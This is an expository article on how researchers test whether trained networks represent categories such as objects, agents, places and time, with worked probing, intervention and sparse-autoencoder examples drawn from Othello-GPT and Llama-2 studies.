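# Which basic categories trained models use to represent the world: objects, agents, space, time and cause

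## What does it mean to say that a model has a category such as "object"?

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple steps, mostly multiplications and additions. Adjustable numbers called parameters determine what those steps do, and a large network has billions of them. A training procedure sets them automatically. It starts from random values, runs the network on examples, measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The training objective is the quantity this procedure improves, such as accuracy in predicting the next word of a text. Activations are the numbers the network computes between input and output. Because they change with every input, while parameters normally stay fixed after training, researchers look at activations to find out what a network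 represents about a particular picture or sentence.

Four kinds of network matter here. Language models predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. Image encoders turn a picture into activations that other programs can use, for example to label the picture. Video encoders do the same for video, and are often trained by hiding part of a video and having the network predict it. Learned simulators predict what happens next in an environment, often given an action, so that a robot or a game-playing program can test a plan before acting on it. These kinds overlap. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), for example, describes a design in which a learned simulator uses an encoder to compress each observation into an internal state.

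None of these training objectives refers to objects, agents or causes. A language model, for example, is trained only to predict the next word. It may still learn to sort what it represents into a few basic kinds, which are called categories here: object, agent, place, time and cause. Dog and chair are concepts but not categories in this sense, because both fall under object.

### Two senses of "world model"

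Much of the research on this question uses the phrase "world model", which researchers apply to two different things. The idea behind both dates back to at least 1943. That year, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism carries a small-scale model of outside reality in its head and tries out alternatives on it before acting.

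In one sense, a world model is a whole network trained as a simulator. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, describe its core task as predicting the next state from the current state and an action. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) traces this usage to a 2018 proposal by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had an agent plan inside a simulator it had learned. Researchers who train agents by reward ask whether the simulator improves the agent's decisions, while researchers in computer vision often use "world model" for a generator of video or 3D scenes and judge it by how the frames look.

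In the other sense, a world model is a part of a network's activations from which one can read off the state of the world that the input describes. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses the term this way and points out that a network built as a simulator does not necessarily contain such a model. Accurate predictions don't show that it does either. The paper gives the example of a program that predicts every next position in tic-tac-toe without error by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, but has no model of the game in any useful sense. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, similarly warns that video generators can produce strikingly realistic futures and still lose track of whatever is out of view.

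We can call the map an "internal world model" and the predictive network a "learned simulator". A learned simulator may lack an internal world model, and a language model may have one even though nobody built it as a simulator.

### When does a network contain a map?

Li and colleagues define the map sense in a way that an experimenter can check. They call whatever produces the data the world, W. An observation function α turns a state of W into an input X, as a camera turns a room into an image, and the network turns X into an output Y. They split the network in two somewhere in the middle. The first part, f₁, computes the activations Z at the split from X, and the second part, f₂, computes Y from Z.

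The last ingredient is a model space M, a simplified description of the world that leaves nearly everything out. Two routes lead from the world to this description. The direct route is a function φ, which stands for what a person would report on inspecting the world. The other route runs through the network: observe the world, compute the activations, then apply a function g that reads the description off them. The activations contain a world model if both routes end at the same place for every state w of the world:

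φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

No real network satisfies this exactly, and Li and colleagues accept a good approximation, without fixing how good it has to be.

One example is a network that Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte of text, roughly the next character. They found that one of its 4,096 units had a high value after favourable text and a low value after unfavourable text. Using only a threshold on that value, they sorted IMDB film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy. A classifier that used all 4,096 units reached 92.88%, so the single unit held nearly all the information about sentiment that the network retained.

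In the definition's terms, W is the world in which people bought things and wrote reviews, and it includes their moods. The observation function α is the writing and collecting of the reviews, X is the text, and Y is the next character. M is the writer's sentiment. A human labeller who reads the review supplies φ, and g picks out the value of the one unit.

The functions φ and g have to be simple, or the definition can be satisfied trivially. If any g were allowed, an experimenter could choose one at random, define M as its output, and define φ as the route through the network, so the two routes would agree by construction. Li and colleagues therefore require both functions to come from classes chosen in advance. The class for g might be weighted sums of the activations, or the values of single units. The class for φ might be whatever a person can describe and a labeller can quickly judge,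 though this is vague. A complicated g would also make it hard to tell whether the network or g had computed the result. If it takes a second large network to extract a ball's position from the activations, the experimenter has learned almost nothing about the first network except that it preserved information already in the input.

### Is the map already in the input?

Requiring a simple readout does not rule out every trivial case. In a black image with one white ball of fixed size, always wholly in view, the ball's horizontal position is the average of the pixels' horizontal coordinates, weighted by brightness. Because the total brightness never changes, this average is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Recovering the position from a network's activations with another weighted sum therefore shows nothing about what the network does, since the same method works on the raw image.

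Li and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that a world model be "learned": no function as simple as g may give the same result when applied directly to the input. This condition is harder to meet than it looks, because simple functions of the input can already recover facts about the world. Word co-occurrence statistics contain a rough linear model of facts such as which capital belongs to which country. The mathematician Floris Takens proved that a short run of measurements of a single quantity can contain the full state of a much larger physical system. If two successive video frames each give a ball's position, subtracting one position from the other gives its velocity.

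It is not always clear what counts as "as simple as g". For the sentiment unit, g uses one number, and no single character of a review reveals the writer's mood, so the unit strictly meets the condition. But Radford and colleagues compare it with an older classifier that uses a weighted sum over short sequences of words and got 91.87% on the same film reviews. That classifier needed thousands of labelled examples to find its weights, and counting word sequences is already one step away from raw characters. Still, most of what the unit tracks can be recovered fairly directly from the text. Where the input and the activations are hard to compare, Li and colleagues suggest replacing the trained network with a random function. If g can find the same description in the random activations, training did not put it there.

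They add a matching condition on the output side, calling a world model "emergent" when no equally simple function recovers it from the output. If the task is to report the ball's position, for example, we would expect the activations to contain that position.

### What a category adds

A network can pass all of these tests for the position of a ball without having the category "object". The model space M is only a list of numbers. One number may track the ball's horizontal position, another its colour and another its speed, but the definition doesn't require the network to represent these as properties of the same thing.

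If a second white ball of the same size is added to the black image, the weighted sum of pixels gives the midpoint between the balls, where there may be nothing at all. To get the position of either ball, some part of the computation first has to divide the white pixels into two groups. A related problem arises if one ball is red and the other blue. Suppose we can read from a network's activations that there is something red, something blue, something on the left and something on the right. All four facts are true whether the red ball is on the left or the right. To distinguish the two scenes, the network has to represent which features belong to the same thing, which is called binding.

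Binding is part of what the category requires, and developmental psychology offers a fuller account. In *Core systems in human cognition*, Kinzler and Spelke (2007) describe infants' representation of objects by principles that pick out which things are objects and support inferences about how they will behave. Objects hold together as connected, bounded wholes (cohesion), move along connected, unobstructed paths (continuity), and change each other's motion if and only if they touch (contact). By contrast, infants expect agents to pursue goals by efficient means, and do not apply the contact principle to them. On this account, object and agent are two categories because different expectations follow from being one or the other.

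An experiment with four-month-olds illustrates what picking out an object involves. Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke showed infants a straight rod with its middle hidden behind a block. Once the infants grew bored and looked away, the researchers removed the block to reveal either one whole rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. Infants look longer at what is new to them. Those who had seen the rod at rest looked equally long at both displays, so they apparently hadn't perceived it as either one rod or two. Those who had seen the visible ends move back and forth together did perceive a single connected object.

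The category "object" is also more abstract than any concept under it. Spelke (2023) notes in *Précis of What Babies Know* that the same expectations apply to a car and a grape, and according to Kinzler and Spelke, infants do not extend them to a pile of sand. In another experiment that Spelke reviews, two familiar objects of different shape and colour came out from behind a screen in turn. When the screen was removed, young infants found one object no more surprising than two. They evidently did not infer from the difference in appearance that there were two objects, although they could follow objects that moved and disappeared. Something can therefore have the category "object" while having little grasp of concepts such as "cup" or "duck".

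One way to apply this to networks is to require more of the model space M than Li and colleagues do. M would need a repeated structure, with one part for each object present and the same format in every part, so that a single function could read the colour of any object. The contents of each part should also change together as the object moves, and persist when it goes out of view. A network may meet some of these requirements but not others, in which case a plain yes or no about whether it has the category "object" would be misleading.

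### Readable, used, general

Evidence about a network's internal states comes in three grades, and the sentiment unit has been through all of them.

Information is *readable* if a simple function can recover it from the activations. Researchers usually find that function by training a probe, a small model that predicts some fact about the world from the activations. The 92.30% result on film reviews is evidence that information is readable in this sense.

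A network *uses* information if its output depends on it. Information can be readable without being used. Li and colleagues imagine activations that fall into two halves, with the world model in one half and the rest of the network connected only to the other. A probe would find the world model even though it had no effect on the output. This is plausible because a network has so many activations that some weighted sum of them will often match a simple fact by chance. Researchers can test whether information is used by changing the activations and observing the output. Radford and colleagues held the sentiment unit at its positive or negative extreme while the network wrote reviews, and the reviews came out favourable or unfavourable to match. The control was imperfect, since some of the negative reviews still contained a cheerful sentence. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On interpretability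 and feature representations*, urge caution about reading so much into single neurons, though Li and colleagues judge their results unclear.

Li and colleagues call a world model with such an effect "causal". For them, it only has to account for some aspect of the output, here the sentiment of the text, because one unit could hardly determine the next character. A world model that determined the entire output would be a stronger finding. They think this is possible for small networks trained on made-up tasks, such as arithmetic, but unlikely for ChatGPT.

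Information is *general* if it works the same way in cases unlike those in which researchers found it. The sentiment network did worse here. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, a classifier trained on all of its activations reached 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a plain weighted sum over frequent word sequences. Radford and colleagues suggest that a network trained on product reviews is insensitive to things like hospitality and atmosphere, and OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) notes that the model struggles more the further a text departs from reviews. Quanta Magazine reports a starker case, in which a language model trained to give directions in Manhattan produced nearly perfect routes until researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random. Its performance then collapsed, although a consistent street map would have let it find detours.

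Li and colleagues call a world model "local" if it holds only for some states of the world, and they speculate that local models are the best that can be found in general-purpose systems. This limit would matter more for a category such as "object" than for sentiment, because a representation of objects that works for balls but fails for cups is at best a representation of balls. The grades do not form a strict order, since a probe may work on new cases even though the network never uses the information the probe reads. Each grade therefore needs its own test.

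### Which categories, and who proposed them

The candidate categories come mainly from philosophy and the study of infants. Immanuel Kant held that space and time are the forms of all human perception, and that the mind organises what it perceives under a fixed set of concepts, including substance and cause. He thought the mind brings these forms and concepts to experience rather than deriving them from it.

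Spelke bases her list on experiments. She attributes to infants six systems of "core knowledge", which deal with places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. The systems operate automatically and unconsciously, somewhere between perception and explicit belief. An earlier version of the list, which she published with Kinzler in 2007, had four systems and a possible fifth. Other psychologists dispute how much of this knowledge is innate. The two lists overlap only partly. Spelke's account has no separate system for time, and it covers cause through objects that collide and agents that make things happen.

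| Category | Examples | What follows from belonging to it | Who proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | a ball, a grape | It moves as one whole, on an unbroken path | Spelke; compare Kant's "substance" |
| Agent | a person, a hen | It pursues goals by efficient means | Spelke |
| Place | a mountain top, a shop | It has a distance and direction from other places | Spelke; Kant, as space |
| Time | any event | It comes before, after or together with other events | Kant |
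| Cause | a push, a collision | Without it, the effect would ordinarily not have followed | Kant; in Spelke's account, part of objects and agents |

Researchers in AI alignment, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, use the word "ontology" for the set of objects, categories and actions in terms of which a system reasons. They would like to extract the ontology from a trained network and translate human concepts into it, because an instruction that mentions people, for example, has a definite meaning for the system only if something in its ontology corresponds to people. Some of them doubt that there is an ontology to extract. The word suggests a system that first sorts its input into things and then reasons about them, but a trained network may have no clear boundary between these two stages, or several equally good ones. Li and colleagues give a definition that is compatible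 with this doubt, because it lets the experimenter choose where to divide the network. They also allow that a language model may build up its map over many layers while other computations are already using it.

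## How can one test whether a model has a category?

The tests are easiest to follow on a small network whose world we know completely. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) introduced one such network, Othello-GPT, and researchers have since tried most of the tests on it.

Othello is a board game for two players, who take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 grid. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs change colour. Othello-GPT is a small language model whose "words" are the names of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc and whose "texts" are games. Its task is to predict a legal next move. It has eight layers, or stages of processing, and each layer produces 512 activations for every move. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it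 a board. Training on 20 million games of random legal moves reduced the share of its top predictions that were illegal from 93.29% to 0.01%.

The question is whether the network represents the state of the board. The list of moves does not show this state directly, because a disc may change colour many times after a player places it. A square on a game board is a limited substitute for an object or a place, but the experimenter can always compute its true state and check every method against it.

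### Reading the board with a probe

Suppose a researcher has n examples. For example i, zᵢ is the list of activations and yᵢ is the quantity to predict, such as a ball's horizontal position. A linear probe predicts w·zᵢ + b, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Ridge regression, a common way to fit such a probe, chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·zᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

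The first term is the squared error over all the examples. The second is the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. If we first subtract the averages from the activations and the labels, b drops out and the solution is

w = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹Zᵀy

where Z is a table with one example per row, y is the list of labels and I is the identity matrix. The penalty matters because a probe has so many weights. With 512 activations and only 400 examples, there will usually be weights that fit any 400 labels exactly, even random ones, and then fail on the next example. A larger λ makes such extreme weights costly. Researchers choose λ on examples they did not use for fitting, and measure R² on a further set.

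When the answer is a kind rather than a quantity, the probe computes one weighted sum for each possible answer and converts the sums into probabilities. A nonlinear probe adds an intermediate layer, which computes many weighted sums and replaces the negative ones with zero. The probe then takes weighted sums of the results. It can therefore detect combinations such as "exactly one of these two conditions holds", which no single weighted sum can. Some researchers prefer nonlinear probes because a network might encode useful facts as such combinations.

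The choice of probe made a large difference on Othello-GPT. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares in every layer, while nonlinear probes got the error down to 1.7%. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls that she was not impressed, because the activations might hold only a compressed list of the moves, and a powerful enough probe could work out the board from that list by itself. Conclusions about whether video models remember hidden objects can also depend on the size of the probe.

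### Did the probe do the work?

The simplest of several useful comparisons is with the majority-class baseline, the score from always giving the most common answer. Always answering "empty" is wrong on about 47% of Othello squares, so an error rate of 20% is less impressive than it sounds.

As with the white ball, we should also try the same probe on the raw input. In Othello, discs never leave the board, so a weighted sum of the moves is enough to work out which squares are occupied. To learn much about what the network has computed, we have to probe for the colour of the discs.

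Another comparison uses an untrained network with random parameters. Linear probes on this network were wrong on 26.7% to 28.9% of squares, only a few points worse than after training. Nonlinear probes were wrong on about 26%, against 1.7% after training. This partly answers Mitchell's objection, because the untrained network also passes on a good deal of information about the moves, yet the same nonlinear probe could not work out the board from it. But training might still have put the list of moves into a more convenient form without computing the board.

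In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check on the probe itself. In a control task, the researcher gives each word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. Since the labels mean nothing, a probe can succeed only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

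Suppose, for example, that we want to know whether a language model marks nouns that name agents, such as "hen" and "nurse". We collect 200 nouns with ten sentences each, train a probe on eight of each noun's sentences and test it on the other two, which gives 400 test cases. For the control task we toss a coin once for every noun. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Probe | Real labels | Coin-toss labels | Selectivity |
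|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 376 of 400 (94%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 94 − 60 = 34 points |
| Nonlinear | 384 of 400 (96%) | 364 of 400 (91%) | 96 − 91 = 5 points |

The nonlinear probe is slightly more accurate, but it could have done almost as well by memorising which nouns go with which label. The linear probe's result is better evidence about the language model.

Hewitt and Liang found a similar pattern when they probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Shrinking the nonlinear probe's intermediate layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy.

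However, high accuracy on a control task does not always count against the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that looked highly selective by other measures still scored 74.48% on random labels, probably because activations usually identify the current word, so a label tied to that word can be partly recovered from them. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure reflects the effort of extracting the information as well as the final accuracy.

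A control should also test for the shortcut a probe is most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes activations from successive positions in a model's written reasoning, where a probe could score well just by detecting the position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled labels.

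### The wrong labels

Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded from the failure of the linear probes that Othello-GPT's representation of the board was fundamentally nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the probes had failed because of their labels. They kept the same network but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was. The table gives the highest accuracy they report for any layer.

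| Labels | Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| black, white, empty | linear | 75.0% |
| black, white, empty | nonlinear | 98.7% |
| mine, yours, empty | linear | 99.6% |

The labels mattered so much because a linear probe that can tell whether a disc belongs to the player to move can still fail to tell its colour. Let s be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black when s × t = +1 and white when s × t = −1. A linear probe on s and t computes a weighted sum, a·s + b·t + c. In the two cases where the disc is black, the sum equals c + a + b and c − a − b, which average to c. In the two cases where it is white, the sum equals c + a − b and c − a + b, which also average to c. Because the averages are equal, no choice of weights can put both black cases above both white ones.

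Nanda and colleagues measured an error of 25% for linear probes with the black and white labels, which fits this explanation. About 47% of squares are occupied, so a probe that found every occupied square but guessed the colour at random would be wrong on about 23.5% of squares.

A failed probe shows only that the activations don't encode the chosen labels in the chosen form. The model may still have the category but encode it differently from how the researcher described it. For example, if a network represents where a chair is relative to the camera, a linear probe for the chair's compass direction may fail even though the network does represent location. Negative probe results are therefore much weaker evidence than positive ones, unless the researcher has tried several descriptions.

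### Unfamiliar cases

Researchers usually test a probe on examples drawn at random from the same collection as its training examples. With video, this can test very little, because neighbouring frames may be nearly identical. A more demanding test holds out whole groups. For example, researchers can train a probe on balls and cups and test it on chairs, or train a probe of geographical location on some countries and test it on others. If the probe still works, the activations encode the category in a similar way across the groups. If it fails, the network may use a different code for each group, or the training groups may have been too few or too alike to reveal a shared one.

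Researchers can also withhold a whole group of examples from training. Othello has four possible opening moves, and Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a version of Othello-GPT on games that never began with one of them, C5. Still, only 0.02% of its predictions in test games were illegal moves. The network could not have memorised games it had never seen, though it may have seen some of the same boards, because different sequences of moves can lead to the same position.

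Ordinary Othello probes also lack generality because they use separate weights for each square. Fitting a probe to C4 doesn't help us read D4, so these probes cannot show the repeated structure that a category requires.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for such a structure in Othello-GPT. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, explain the underlying idea, which is to represent contents ("fillers") and positions ("roles") separately and then bind them. In Othello, the state of a square would be the filler f and the square itself the role r. The activations are then approximately

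h = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ

where f ⊗ r is the table of all products of a number in f with a number in r. To read square j, we multiply h by a vector uⱼ chosen so that rⱼ·uⱼ = 1 and rᵢ·uⱼ = 0 for every other square. All the terms but one vanish, leaving fⱼ. A single function can then judge the state of any square.

Lee and colleagues found that this scheme captures the distinction between squares and colours in Othello-GPT. Zhang and McCoy applied it to sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with the words as fillers and the grammatical positions as roles. It accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the activations of the large language models they tested, and linear probes they built from the formula performed about as well as probes trained in the usual way. All the sentences had the same form, so we can't tell from this how well the scheme describes ordinary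 text.

### Changing the board

An intervention tests whether the network uses the information a probe can decode. The researcher changes the activations so that the probe's output indicates a different state of the world, runs the rest of the network, and checks whether the network's output fits the new state.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues did this for one square at a time. They repeatedly adjusted the activations in whichever direction made their nonlinear probe more confident of the new colour, then compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. They counted every missing legal move and every illegal one as an error. Editing the activations reduced the average number of errors per case from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This second result is particularly strong evidence,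 because the network cannot have memorised moves for boards that never occur.

Nanda and colleagues got similar results more simply, by adding a multiple of the linear probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc.

Both teams edited several layers at once. In one example, Li, Hopkins and colleagues flipped a disc in one layer and the next layer flipped it back, because other activations still carried the original information. A failed edit in a single layer is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use the board.

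Researchers often use activation patching when they have no probe to steer by. They run the network on a clean input and on a corrupted one, and then run the corrupted input again with some activations copied from the clean run. Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *One Lens, Many Worlds*, apply the method to learned simulators and measure its effect by the recovery rate

(m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

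where m is some measure of the output. To take invented numbers, if the right answer has a probability of 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.7 after patching, the recovery rate is 0.6 / 0.8 = 75%. The copied activations then carry most of what distinguishes the two inputs, which may include more than the category of interest.

An ablation removes part of a network's internal activity, for instance by setting activations to zero. If the output gets worse, the network probably depended on what was removed, although removing almost anything may do some damage. A control ablation of similar size helps to distinguish specific dependence from general damage. If the output stays the same, the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. For this reason, *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns against treating the ablation of a single direction as a test of necessity. A new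 probe, fitted after the ablation, can show whether the information remains.

### One model of the board or many local rules?

The interventions show that Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board affects its moves, but they don't show how the network computes that representation. A person would update the board move by move. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT can't do this, because a game has up to 60 moves and the network has only eight layers for successive steps.

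In 2024, student researchers reported that the network relies instead on many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, one unit implements the rule that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. These rules are sometimes wrong or conflict with each other, but together they nearly always produce the right board. Mitchell compares this to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the positions of planets fairly well by piling up special cases. She doubts that such a system could adapt to a 10 by 10 board.

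Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested the claim on a larger scale. For each unit, they searched for a short rule, made up of yes-or-no questions about the board, that predicted its activation. In the sixth of the eight layers (numbered 5 in the paper), these rules accounted for more than 70% of the variation in 913 of 2,048 units. They then ablated the units whose rules matched one pattern of discs that makes a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different pattern made the same move legal.

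The tenfold difference supports the rules, but the low absolute figure means the network usually found the move some other way. Singh and colleagues draw the same conclusion and cite evidence of circuits for flipping discs that do not work by such rules. Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game onwards, the network sometimes computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its representation of the board is complete. Editing that representation still changed the network's predictions in these late positions.

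Neither side disputes that the board state can be read from the network and that the network uses it, but they disagree about how general the computation behind it is. A rule about A4, B4 and C4 applies only to those squares, so the network may have no general representation of "a line of trapped discs". The network could still store the results of these rules in the common format that Lee and colleagues describe, because a network can store facts of a certain kind in the same way even if it works them out in different ways.

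### Surprise and consistency

Researchers can run some tests without a theory about where in the network a category might be. One is the violation-of-expectation test, adapted from experiments that measure how long infants look. The researcher shows a model a possible event and an impossible one that match in every other way. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen in both videos, then either comes out on the other side or vanishes. The model passes a pair if its prediction error is higher for the impossible event, so guessing gives an expected score of 50%.

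For some learned simulators, Challagundla and colleagues measure surprise inside the network. The simulator produces a probability distribution over its next internal state before it receives an observation, then revises that distribution afterwards. Surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

The videos of possible and impossible events must be closely matched, because prediction error also rises with flicker, fast motion or anything else that is hard to predict. Even with good matching, a pass shows only that the model's predictions favour the possible event. The model may predict that a ball will persist because balls rarely vanish in its training videos, without representing the ball as a lasting object. A failure is also ambiguous, since a model that represents the ball may still make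 predictions too blurred for the error to rise when the ball vanishes.

In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) ran a related test on Othello-GPT. They gave it games containing an illegal move and measured whether its activations changed by an unusual amount from one move to the next around that point. Their score ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time. The figure was 76% for moves to an empty square that trapped no discs and 60% for moves to an occupied square. The activations respond to rule violations, but the scores for legal and illegal moves overlap too much to identify single violations reliably.

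Behavioural tests examine only a model's output, to check whether it is consistent with a single underlying state. If two sequences of Othello moves lead to the same board, the same next moves are legal after both, so a network that tracks the board should predict the same ones. Cao and colleagues describe how Keyon Vafa and colleagues applied this test to two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games treated identical boards alike. The version trained on championship games accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones.

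Cao and colleagues take this to show that a network can still rely on memorised sequences when its legal-move predictions and the board decoded from it are almost perfect. The 2022 championship network is an imperfect example, because its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time and the best nonlinear probe misread 9.4% of the squares. Still, the test revealed an inconsistency that average accuracy would have hidden. Researchers can similarly check whether a learned simulator stays consistent over a long rollout, or whether the predictions of a network trained on planetary orbits imply a single law of gravity.

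We cannot infer how a network works from consistent behaviour alone, since a lookup table like the one for tic-tac-toe would also behave consistently. Behavioural tests are therefore most useful for showing what a network fails to track. If a network treats the same board as two different states, it does not fully track the board, regardless of what a probe can read from its activations.

### Starting without labels

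Every probe begins with labels that a person chose, and the Othello case shows how badly that can go. A sparse autoencoder starts from the activations alone. It is a small network that rewrites a list of activations z as a longer list of features f, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs z from f:

f = σ(Wₑz + b), with training to minimise ‖z − W_d f‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The matrices Wₑ and W_d hold the parameters for encoding and decoding, and b is a list of constants. The function σ sets negative values to zero or, in one common version, keeps only the k largest features. The first term of the objective penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises the total size of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. Afterwards the researcher looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and tries to identify what they have in common. If a feature were active for balls,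 grapes and chairs, it would be a candidate for the category "object".

Othello-GPT can be used to test sparse autoencoders because we know which features they should find. Robert Huben and colleagues reported in 2024 that their sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board-state features, even though linear probes can read nearly the whole board. On a different task, Cao and colleagues repeated their search for illegal moves with eight types of sparse autoencoder, and the best raised the score from 68% to about 75%.

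Features should count as the network's own units only if they don't depend on chance in the autoencoder's training. Researchers check this by training several autoencoders on the same activations from different random starting values and looking for matching features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions exceeds 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Work published in 2025 found that autoencoders trained this way can learn substantially different features.

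More recent results show that the share of features that recur across runs depends heavily on how many features the autoencoder can use at a time. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), after training on a billion tokens (words or fragments of words), about 64% of features recurred when the autoencoder could use 64 at a time, about 56% when it could use 128, and close to zero when it could use 256. The network under study was the same throughout, so at least some of these features must reflect the autoencoder more than the network. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that automatic labelling can give plausible descriptions to features even in random settings, so an intelligible label doesn't show that a feature reflects the network.

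The same paper found that features that do not recur individually across runs can together span a region of the activations, called a subspace, that does recur. It is as if each run drew its axes at a different angle on the same sheet of paper. A category such as "object" might occupy such a subspace without having any single feature of its own. If so, a researcher who finds a promising feature would do better to identify the subspace around it, check that other runs recover that subspace, and intervene on all of it.

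## Do models represent places and dates?

A network can represent one aspect of space or time without representing the others. It may encode the coordinates of places it knows by name, including that Rome is south-east of Paris. It may represent the positions of objects in a particular scene, such as a cup on a table. Or it may use an internal map of its surroundings to navigate. Researchers have tested these abilities on different kinds of network, and evidence for one ability is not evidence for the others.

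### Coordinates from names

Most work on named places builds on Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They collected names of places, people, artworks and news events, ran each name through models from Meta's Llama-2 family, and recorded the activations at the last token. They fitted ridge-regression probes to these activations to predict the latitude and longitude of each place, or the date associated with each person, work or event. The table gives R² on names not used to train the probes, for the smallest and largest models in the family.

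| Dataset | Names | Predicted | R², 7 billion parameters | R², 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | latitude, longitude | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| US places | 29,997 | latitude, longitude | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | latitude, longitude | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.788 | 0.885 |
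| News headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Gurnee and Tegmark expected probes to do badly on the New York data, because most of its entries are obscure places such as schools, churches and public housing. Nonlinear probes hardly helped, reaching 0.926 for world places in the largest model. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, so the network seems to compute the location as it processes the name. It does this without being prompted, and asking for the latitude and longitude made little difference to accuracy. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy noticeably.

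### A map made of country labels

A probe could draw such a map by itself, as Gurnee and Tegmark point out. Take three invented countries with two towns each. Arvia's towns lie at latitudes 58° and 62° north, Belmar's at 37° and 43°, and Corda's at 8° and 12°. Suppose the network knows only which country each town is in. Its activations hold three numbers, a, b and c, where a is 1 for towns in Arvia and 0 for all others, and b and c do the same for Belmar and Corda. Nothing in these numbers puts Arvia north of Belmar. But a linear probe can learn the weights

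latitude = 60a + 40b + 10c

and miss each town by only 2 or 3 degrees. The squared errors add up to 34, against 2,567 for always guessing the average latitude, so R² = 1 − 34/2,567 ≈ 0.99. The probe got the order of the countries from its training labels, and the map has only three distinct points on it.

This works on real places too. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) calculated that predicting each place to be at the average position of its country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude on Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset. Those scores are higher than any of their Llama-2 probes achieved.

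Holding out a country separates the two possibilities. If Corda is missing from the training towns, training gives c no weight, and the probe places both of Corda's towns at 50°, the average of the four training towns. If the activations contained a latitude coordinate, the probe would place Corda's towns near 10°.

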